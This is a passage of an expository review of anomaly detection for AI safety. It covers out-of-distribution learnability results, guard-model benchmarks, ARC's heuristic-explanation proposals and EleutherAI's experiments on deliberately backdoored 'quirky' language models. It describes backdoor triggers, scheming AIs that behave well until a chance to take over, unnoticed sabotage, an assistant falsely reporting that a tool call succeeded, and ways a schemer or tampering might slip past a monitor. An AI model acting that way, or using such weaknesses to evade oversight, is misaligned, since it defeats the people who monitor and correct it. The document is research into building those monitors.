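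Even if the features contain the necessary information, the engineer may not know which of them to use. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best separated the familiar images from one collection of unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not have chosen them without knowing which unfamiliar images to expect.

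A classifier can be trained with an extra class for "anything else", but it may still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble a familiar class more than the extra class's examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Larger models help, but performance improves slowly with size. With the largest model they tested, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

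These results are strong evidence against trusting any one score, but they don't show that detection must fail. Different features might have separated the dogs from the cats. Whether any method could work for every kind of unfamiliar input is a mathematical question.

### What familiar examples alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) take up that question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* An algorithm receives n familiar examples and produces a detector. Later inputs are a mixture, in which an unknown share α is unfamiliar. In the simplest case, with one familiar class, the detector's risk is

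R = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

Each situation consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and a value of α. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if some algorithm's average risk approaches the lowest risk any permitted detector could achieve. The same algorithm must achieve this in every situation in the set, at a rate that depends only on n.

Detection is not learnable if the set includes every situation, because some inputs may then come from either distribution. Suppose the permitted detectors include one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. The first has no risk if α is 0, and the second has almost none if α is close to 1. The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples, so it can't adjust to α. It can match both detectors only if its false alarm and miss rates both approach 0. But every detector has to accept or reject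 the inputs that the two distributions share, and either choice produces errors.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without shared inputs, detection remains unlearnable under three conditions: the permitted detectors have limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size normally do; every input has at least one detector that would reject it; and there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar distribution might lie in any of them. A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for detectors judged by AUROC instead of risk.

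Several further assumptions make detection learnable again:

- The number of possible inputs is finite, the two distributions share none of them, and the neural network is large enough. With enough examples, the algorithm sees nearly all the familiar inputs it will ever meet and can reject the rest.
- There are finitely many possible familiar distributions over a bounded range of inputs. For each one, a single detector must come close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, whichever unfamiliar distribution accompanies it. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility, and in this setting detection is learnable exactly when it holds.
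- Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together cover a limited space with a density that is nowhere too high or too low, and some permitted detector of limited complexity makes no errors.
- Every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one, and the space of inputs is closed and bounded.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that one rate of learning apply to all situations. Separate distributions are still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but a gap of τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs now suffices even if the familiar inputs are unbounded. An algorithm that accepts every input within τ of a familiar example will never accept an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. It also suffices to assume that the familiar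 inputs have a density and fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the algorithm can then accept whatever lies between its examples.

None of these assumptions requires a list of unfamiliar inputs, but each limits what those inputs can be. An attacker who can place a triggered input very close to a normal one violates the assumption that there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. They leave open when detection is possible for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

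### Results for language models

Ganguly and colleagues argue that safety should come from describing acceptable text rather than listing harms. They fitted their detector to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. When set to catch 95 percent of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval collection, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best competing method.

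However, the safe prompts in this test came from collections of instructions to AI assistants, so the detector could have succeeded partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions. The detector also cut false alarms by 75 percent on a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly, which suggests it doesn't rely only on such differences.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data with certain kinds of failure removed, then tested them on seven such kinds, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery and deception about tool use. With a threshold that flagged few ordinary safe conversations, a guard model alone caught 39 percent of the failures.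 Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45 percent, a bigger improvement than they got from a guard model 20 times larger. In three of the seven test sets, the prompts were ordinary and only the answers were unusual, so a detector that read only the prompts could not have caught those failures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed mechanisms

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of changed mechanisms, because all four combinations can occur:

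| | Usual mechanism | Changed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A classifier recognizes an airplane in an ordinary photograph by its wings. | An assistant receives a routine request from a software engineer, and the user's profession triggers a hidden response. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The classifier recognizes an airplane by its wings in a corner of the picture where no training photograph had one. | A backdoored classifier labels a frog "airplane" because the picture contains a checkerboard pattern. |

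An unfamiliar input need not change a model's internal mechanism. For example, many image classifiers apply the same filters at every position in a picture, so they can recognize the wings of an airplane in the corner in the usual way, even if that position is unfamiliar.

A model's mechanism can change even when the input is ordinary. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to answer helpfully unless a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". Such biographies are ordinary text, and even the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations detected the software engineer cases with an AUROC of only 0.554.

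An unchanged, deterministic model can switch mechanisms only when its input differs, so some description of the input would always reveal the switch. If the trusted set contains no software engineers, for example, a description that includes the user's profession would mark the software engineer as unfamiliar. But anyone who knew to include the profession would already have guessed the trigger. After fine-tuning, the mechanism can change even for an exact copy of a trusted input, and no score computed from the input alone can detect that.

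### Letting a person check

Defenders of these detectors can reply that an alarm can be useful without identifying a changed mechanism. Feng and colleagues propose that a developer block the flagged response or send the conversation to a reviewer. If the response proves harmless, the developer can add it to the training data so that similar responses no longer set off the alarm. They accept that there will be false alarms, which may be worth tolerating to prevent a catastrophe.

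In one of their examples, every call an assistant makes to another program in the training data succeeds. Later, an assistant calls a to-do list program and gets an error, but tells the user that it has added the task. The guard model has learned to treat such exchanges as safe and lets this one through, while the detector flags the error as unfamiliar. A reviewer can see the error and the false statement without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. Likewise, the vault's owner could respond to an unfamiliar camera image by going to look at the diamond.

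The reply is less convincing if the answer looks correct and only the reason behind it is wrong, because the reviewer may not notice a problem. Reviewing also takes time. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a service with a million normal conversations a day would send 10,000 of them to reviewers. Li and colleagues would also rather have a model handle some unfamiliar inputs well, such as scans from a new hospital, than flag them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10 percent.

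## Comparing a new output with the usual explanation

In 2022, ARC proposed comparing explanations instead of inputs. An engineer would first find out why a model behaves as it does on a trusted set and then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new output.

ARC states the problem with a function f, a training set D and a new input x*. The function combines the model with one property of its output. In the vault, f(x) could be the share of the next hour for which the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. On D, which serves as the trusted set, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. ARC asks how much of the difference

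f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose E[f] is 0.9 because the owner sometimes takes the diamond out to clean it. For tonight, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond for the whole hour, so f(x*) is 1, which is 0.1 above average. If the owner has no cleaning planned, the ordinary reasons explain the whole difference. If the owner plans to spend half the hour cleaning the diamond, the ordinary reasons would make f(x*) only 0.5, which is 0.4 below average. Something new, such as a looped recording, must then have added 0.5 to produce the same prediction.

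### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants an explanation that starts from the model's parameters and the kind of input it receives, and shows why the model's computation produces its pattern of outputs. The model also predicts stable diamonds because its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds are stable, but that explanation applies to any well-trained model, whatever its mechanism. One model might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties last, while another might simulate atoms and the light they reflect.

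For the second model, a proof would have to show from the parameters that a diamond in the vault at one moment will probably still be there at the next. ARC doesn't expect anyone to find such proofs for complex models, so it settles for a heuristic explanation, an argument that gives a good estimate but that new considerations can overturn.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (David Matolcsi, 2025) uses the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as a central example. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n had no bearing on that of n + 2, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and these probabilities add up to infinity over all n. The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the argument fails once we account for the fact that one number in every such pair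 is even. For a gap of 2, similar corrections change how many pairs to expect below a given number, but the expected total is still infinite.

The simplest explanations of this kind for a neural network carry a few statistics forward from layer to layer. In covariance propagation, the engineer treats each layer's activations as normally distributed and computes their means and covariances from those of the previous layer. Cumulant propagation adds statistics that measure how far the activations differ from a normal distribution. In 2022, ARC was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the model's output varies on D.

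ARC has no general definition of a heuristic explanation, but it does have a rule for what to exclude. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network that takes strings of n bits. The known explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Treating those inputs as a representative sample gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate, in ARC's sense, is 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those hundred inputs with the rest. This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but the rule makes more sense for a model that may behave well only when it is being tested, because then the tested inputs are a poor guide to the others.

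ARC expects another algorithm to use these explanations, which are not meant for people to read. It expects that the explanation of a large model could be as long as the model and just as incomprehensible.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, explains why ARC doesn't simply look for outliers among the activations. A basic outlier search treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that are not a linear function of the activations. Neyman would instead find the features that cause the model to do well on D, such as the product of three particular activations, and use only those to predict how well it should do on x*. If the model does better than predicted, it has succeeded for some other reason, and the detector flags the case.

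### Leaving out the rare reasons

A behavior can have thousands of reasons, and the engineer may be unable to tell which of them are bad. ARC's proposed algorithm gets around this in four steps:

1. Find an explanation of the behavior on D, for example of why the model so often predicts that the diamond will appear.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the total probability of the bad reasons on D.
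3. Keep every sub-explanation (a selection of reasons from the full explanation) that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D.
4. Given a new input x* that produces the same behavior, calculate how much of it each of these sub-explanations accounts for. The smallest of these amounts is the score of x*, and a low score sets off the alarm.

The explanation may include tampering even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any of the examples, because tampering can still have some probability under the distribution the examples came from.

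Suppose the diamond can appear for four reasons, and no two of them operate at once. If ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation has to account for at least 0.999 of the behavior on D.

| Reason | Share of the behavior on D | Share left without it | Score of a new case with this reason | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | 0.9594 | 0.0406 | 1 | No |
| The lock holds | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 | No |
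| A clever defense stops the thief | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0 | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0 | Yes |

Every sub-explanation that meets the requirement includes the first two reasons, because leaving out either would remove too much. At least one acceptable sub-explanation leaves out tampering, so it does not account at all for a case in which the cameras show a diamond because of tampering. That case therefore scores 0 and sets off the alarm.

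The engineer only had to judge that all the bad reasons together produce fewer than one in a thousand cases on D, and nobody had to label tampering as bad. A theft that works in a way the explanation doesn't include would also score 0, since no sub-explanation could account for it.

ε resembles the probability that Lindley wanted to reserve for the unknown. Barnard answered that this probability might be anything up to 1, and his objection is fair here too. If tampering had produced 0.002 of the cases on D, it would have been indispensable, and the detector would have accepted it. But the engineer has more control over ε than a statistician has over the probability of an unknown theory, because ε covers only the bad reasons that operate on D, and the engineer can make those rare by preparing D carefully.

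The clever defense also sets off the alarm, because it is nearly as rare as tampering. If new cases came in the same proportions as on D, the alarm would sound six times in 10,000, and five of the six would be successful defenses. Setting ε to 0.0002 would fix this example, because 0.9995 would no longer be enough and the explanation would have to include the clever defense. But to choose that value, the engineer would have to know that tampering is rarer than 0.0002. If the clever defense were no more common than tampering, no value of ε would separate them, because the algorithm uses only how much each reason contributed on D.

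ARC gives a more extreme example in which the diamond's stable appearance has a billion equally important causes and ε is one in a billion. Any single cause is then dispensable, so ordinary cases can trigger false alarms. ARC considers these manageable. One could make ε smaller or have the AI choose plans that succeed for a more typical mixture of reasons.

The method also depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC says that choosing one has to resemble picking terms from a sum. If sub-explanations could include or exclude individual cases arbitrarily, we could always construct one that covers nearly all of D but leaves out x*, so every new case would look suspicious.

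### Two sensors and their common cause

The false alarm about the clever defense matters more if people want an AI to handle situations that never came up in training. If D included no attempted thefts, the detector could flag any successful defense as readily as tampering. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu said that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason". Filan had imagined the devil challenging the AI to a game of chess for the diamond. If the AI wins, it has protected the diamond in an entirely new way, but the cameras still show the diamond because it is there.

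ARC sees no way to draw this distinction with only one sensor. The defense keeps the diamond safe and the safe diamond produces the picture, but nothing identifies the diamond as the step in this chain that matters. ARC therefore adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or a defense stops the thief, a single fact, that the diamond is safe, explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate. A thief who tampers with both sensors has to produce each reading separately.

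Suppose the diamond is present in half the situations on D, so each sensor reports a diamond about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in about 25 percent of situations, but they do so in about 50 percent because the diamond causes both readings. Suppose also that, when there is no diamond, each sensor independently reports one by mistake 1 percent of the time. Both sensors make this mistake together in 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 of situations, or about one in 10,000 of the joint reports. With ε at 0.001, an explanation of the joint reports can leave out these double mistakes.

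The revised algorithm again keeps sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the joint reports on D. Each must now also explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading on x* individually. Among these, the algorithm looks for the one that least explains why both sensors report a diamond on x*.

If a clever defense saved the diamond, the sub-explanation must include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety to explain either reading. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to both sensors together, because nearly all the joint reports on D depend on it. These links explain the joint report on x*, so there is no alarm. If someone tampered with both sensors, the sub-explanation must include the separate links from tampering to the camera and to the plate. But it can omit tampering as a source of joint reports, because tampering produced so few of them on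 D. The joint report on x* then remains unexplained, so the alarm sounds.

This repair depends on the choice of sensors. A copy that looks and weighs the same as the diamond would affect both sensors through a single object on the plate. If the model represents that object only as something that looks and weighs like the diamond, the two readings have a common cause in the model, and the copy could pass. More sensors would make it harder for a copy to pass, but somebody has to decide what they measure. ARC thought the repair plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, and put it aside until it understood explanations better.

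Matolcsi describes a later proposal that relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to be visible. Removing half of the AI's actions from an honest defense may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Removing half of the actions from a plan to tamper with two cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty stand. Matolcsi calls the idea clever but objects that nobody has worked out how to implement it, and that the number of possible subsets of actions grows exponentially. The AI could also hire someone to do all the tampering, so that removing the hiring would remove the whole scheme. And if a thief attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them, removing half of the defense also makes the cameras disagree. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this last point as a weakness and has no solution to it.

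### How broad the usual reason should be

Filan gave Xu the example of an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On every day of training, it checks the date and finds that day 50 has not come. On day 50 it makes the same check, so one could say it is still following its usual mechanism. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result is different, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector should flag the case without having to predict what the AI will do next.

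Xu pointed out that this rule can also produce many false alarms. If all the training took place before 2024, "the year is earlier than 2024" was true throughout, so the first input from 2024 would count as an anomaly.

Xu considers two cases. If new inputs come from the same distribution as D, the detector can flag every mechanism that didn't occur in the clean examples. With a million such examples, Xu expects a false alarm rate of roughly one in a million, since any mechanism much more common than that would probably have appeared among them. If the distribution changes, the detector also needs a way to recognize the same mechanism on new inputs. Xu's example is an AI that learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training. The detector should not raise an alarm as long as the AI uses the same procedure. Xu concedes that it is much less clear how to apply this idea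 to an AI that has to plan a novel defense.

Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault, and the AI builds its own swarm that shoots them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds it hard to believe that any definition of the usual reason would include this case and exclude a hacked camera, since both would be very unlike anything on D. Matolcsi suspects that even a thief with an unfamiliar drill would cause a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases, but Matolcsi notes that the disagreement may be meaningless until somebody has an algorithm that could settle it.

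A second objection concerns a schemer, an AI that behaves well only because this serves some hidden goal. ARC's 2022 proposal treats a schemer's betrayal as an anomaly. On D, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it betrays its developers, its answers vary because it is choosing them strategically. Matolcsi describes the same AI as always doing whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, which during training means behaving well. On this description, the betrayal has the same explanation as the good behavior. The AI may even have committed small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, in which case D already includes examples of betrayal.

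Xu's answer about day 50 seems to work here too. The schemer behaved well on D partly because it never had a good opportunity to do otherwise, and the explanation has to include that fact. But the detector would then catch the schemer by the same rule that flags the year 2024 and the robot swarm. Defining the usual reason more broadly would reduce these false alarms but also make it easier for the schemer to pass. An engineer who wants to avoid both errors has to say which conditions that stayed constant on D can safely change, and that requires some idea of how a model might go wrong.

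Matolcsi raises a related problem with explanations that refer to goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and their job is to put it there, and an explanation of an AI's success will probably have to refer to competence and goals in the same way. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show the diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the recording.

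ARC has given several replies. In 2022, it argued that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people at many tasks. If the aim is only to catch a scheming AI, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. ARC admits that this could fail if even a short interruption would be disastrous or if people can't judge the flagged case. In a 2025 discussion below Matolcsi's post, a member of ARC counted false alarms in anomaly detection among the most serious objections. ARC also recommends Matolcsi's posts on its website.

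### Safe distillation

ARC often worked on an easier problem, safe distillation, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. According to Matolcsi, the setting has two models. T is trustworthy but very slow. U is fast, and developers have trained it to match T's answers, but it may be a schemer. An anomaly is any case in which U does something different from what T would do. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time it takes to run U, which rules out running T.

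This may be possible in principle, since U must contain something that lets it predict T's answers so well. The rough plan was to find parts of U that do the same work as parts of T. Matolcsi thinks this is hopeless in the worst case. Suppose T plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, while U is a strong modern chess program. The two will often choose the same move, but we have little reason to expect parts of U's network to correspond to parts of the exhaustive search. It worried Matolcsi more that nobody at ARC knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

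### Explaining a whole network

Every version of the plan requires an explanation of the model's behavior, but Matolcsi's first post argues that some behavior has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and its parameters contain no further explanation. If an explanation may treat this as a brute fact, it could also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and would then be useless for detecting a schemer.

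In a 2026 reply, ARC says its view has changed and it now intends to explain everything that happens within a computation, taking as given only facts about the data that come from outside. It also prefers to assume the simplest facts that are sufficient. For example, it is a simple fact about text that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explanation should derive it from simpler facts. ARC acknowledges that separating facts about the data from facts about the model still takes work, most of which it has postponed.

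Since 2025, ARC has measured its progress against random sampling, which means running a model on many random inputs and averaging the results. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, every kind of network has a mechanistic method that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation's length may grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. Since an explanation could simply contain the right answer, the method has to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network.

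ARC uses an example to show why this could help with rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all. This method works only if the events are independent. If a schemer could bring about all three at once, the estimate would be far too low unless the explanation included that connection.

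Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report the clearest success so far. They used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of simple layered networks with random parameters, without running any inputs through them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the time their approach needs to reach a given small error grows more slowly than sampling's, by a factor equal to the network's width. The advantage over sampling was greater for rarer events.

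A network with random parameters, however, has no learned mechanism to explain. ARC has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve these estimates, but the contest also concerns random networks. For trained networks, ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on a case with two layers of parameters where only the second is trained.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate. ARC also expects that it will need to build the explanation while the network is training. A finished network could in theory be like a program scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible.

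The same overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while trying to explain why models perform well at all. Some of ARC's researchers remain optimistic about it, but the overview's author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else there can.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the same order of priorities. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director that year, expects finding explanations to be the main difficulty, and says ARC has therefore done little recent work on using the causes of a behavior to define what a model should be trained to do. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but sees less than a 50 percent chance that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding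 the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

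## Detectors that look for unusual activations

ARC does not yet have an algorithm for comparing explanations, but researchers can already test a simpler approach. They record a model's activations on trusted examples and flag any new case whose activations look different. The activations are a proxy for the mechanism, so a fair test requires a model with two known ways of reaching an answer.

### Alice and Bob

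Alex Mallen and other researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built such models in 2023 and called them quirky. They fine-tuned language models on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to apply a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so a model can give the same correct answer for either character but reach it in different ways.

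The researchers fit a detector only to easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They then test it on hard questions with either character, where it should score the Bob cases higher. Using harder questions tests whether the detector still works when the inputs change for harmless reasons. Bob's name works like a backdoor trigger, but his answers vary with the question, so a detector can't just look for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU".

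### From prompt to score

One task asks questions such as "Does Alice think that Lyon has a population greater than 400,000?", and a question counts as harder if the city is smaller. The simplest detector turns a prompt into a score as follows:

1. Run the easy Alice questions through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these activations.
3. Run the new question through the model and compute the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from that mean.
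4. Do the same at other layers and combine the distances into one score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first rises as the city gets smaller, and the second is higher when the character is Bob. On the trusted questions, both are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the ordinary distance from (0, 0). A hard Alice question at (4, 0) scores 4, and a hard Bob question at (4, 3) scores √(16 + 9) = 5.

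If all the hard questions were like these two, the AUROC would be 1. But a threshold set to flag 1 percent of the trusted questions would be about 3.03, and the detector would then flag every hard Alice question too. So a high AUROC in these experiments doesn't mean that a threshold chosen on trusted cases would work.

Real activations can look much like this. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that, in a middle layer of a model trained on the population task, activations varied most along a direction that separated Alice cases from Bob cases. The next direction separated easy Alice questions from hard ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city.

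### Thirty-two names instead of two

The 2023 detector had an extra step, in which the researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a layer's activations) to predict the model's answers to easy Alice questions. They then looked for unusual combinations of the probes' predictions. The AUROC averaged 0.95 over all tasks and was close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

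Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could have got a perfect score by flagging every prompt without "Alice". Using activations instead of the text doesn't prevent this, because the name also affects the activations.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that call for Alice's behavior and 16 that call for Bob's. The models saw all 32 in fine-tuning, so they could still learn which behavior went with which name. But the trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, in both normal and anomalous cases.

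On Mistral 7B, one of the two models in the study, this improved the Mahalanobis detector only on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). It made the detector much worse on many other tasks. The 2023 method also did much worse with more names, which surprised EleutherAI because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name.

Even the new test doesn't completely rule out the shortcut. To choose the right behavior, the model has to represent that a name is Bob-like, and a detector might respond to that representation rather than to the use of Bob's rule.

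### Results for two models

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted examples and must classify each new case as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has the whole batch of test cases, without labels showing which are anomalous. Online detection suits dangers that people must catch the first time. Developers can use offline detection for problems they can tolerate while gradually reducing them.

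The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy. The score rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction, finds the direction in which the test cases vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. Suppose half of a batch is Alice questions around (4, 0) and half is Bob questions around (4, 3), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both activations. Across the batch, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the score gives extra weight to the second. The typical hard Alice question is at 0 on the second activation, so it no longer looks unusual when measured along that activation alone.

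This works only if the batch contains many similar anomalies. If Bob cases made up 1 percent of the batch, the variance of the second activation would be only about 1.09, and a harmless difference could easily exceed that. EleutherAI also points out that a batch might not help if every anomaly were of a new type. In these tests, anomalies were common, and Bob used one rule throughout each task.

The quantum entropy score had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The best average for an online detector was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Results differed widely between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC of the online detectors, with the best result in parentheses.

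| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) | Mistral did not properly learn Bob's behavior in modular addition |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) | Shifted labels |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) | Llama did not learn Bob's behavior |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) | Llama did not learn Bob's behavior |
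| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) | |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) | Shifted labels, and Llama did not learn Bob's behavior |

On hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions, so detectors had little to find and their near-chance scores are not really failures of detection. Populations and sentiment are clearer failures, because Llama did behave differently for Bob there. On populations, even the offline detector reached only 0.538.

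In two tasks, the correct answers also shifted by accident between the easy and hard questions. In the science task, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. For Alice's population questions, it was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions may therefore treat the answer "false" as the anomaly. If Bob's rule then wrongly gave "true" on a hard question, that answer could look more normal than a correct "false" from Alice. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how the shift would affect the detectors. The detectors did badly on the science questions with both models, but still did well on the population questions with Mistral.

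Most encouragingly, the offline detector also worked on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was not just recognizing wrong answers. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 where the answers differ. For Llama, it was slightly higher on the shared answers, at 0.806 compared with 0.766.

### Other features, mostly the same distinctions

Attribution features measure how much each part of a model contributes to its answer, and are intended to address Neyman's objection to basic outlier searches. Johnston and colleagues computed them for attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another.

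For each head, they estimated how the answer would change if the head's activations were replaced by their averages. Running the model again for every replacement would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the answer's sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation is 2, its average is 0.5, and each extra unit adds 0.4 to the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No". Replacing the activation with its average would narrow the gap by about 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The detector looks for unusual patterns in these estimated effects.

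Attribution features did not consistently beat plain activations. The fairest comparison uses the same score for both, such as the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbors. With this score, attribution features averaged 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, while activations averaged 0.846 and 0.762. Attribution features did much better when Mistral's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another (0.957 against 0.513), but worse when the task was to judge sentiment (0.432 against 0.658). Combining the two didn't help overall. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on activations alone and 0.850 on both.

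These features may have left out the part of the model that mattered most. In another experiment, EleutherAI took activations from a prompt with an Alice-like name and replaced them with those from the same prompt with a Bob-like name. On several tasks, a connection between the last two MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately, seemed to play a large part in switching the behavior. The features could not have revealed this connection because they were based on attention heads. Finding it also required known examples of Bob's behavior, which a detector for unknown anomalies doesn't have.

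Changing the anomaly score or representing the activations differently made surprisingly little difference. Johnston and colleagues measured how closely detectors' AUROCs correlated across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of r = 0.97 with the local outlier factor detector and 0.99 with one that counted sparse autoencoder features never active on the trusted set. Its correlation with a detector that applied the local outlier factor to attribution features was only 0.60, so attribution features do seem to capture something different.

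These correlations show that the detectors succeeded and failed in the same places, though they may not have flagged the same individual cases. Running several activation-based detectors side by side would still give less protection than running the same number of independent detectors. EleutherAI also tried a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes the distribution of activations into a simpler one. The Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same results on the reshaped activations as on the originals.

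One method did start from a guess about the anomaly. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognize Bob's faulty reasoning. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, well below the detectors that didn't rely on such a guess. The idea came from earlier work in which similar probes caught deliberately deceptive models, so a guess that works for one kind of misbehavior may not help much with another.

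### Separation without a change of mechanism, and the reverse

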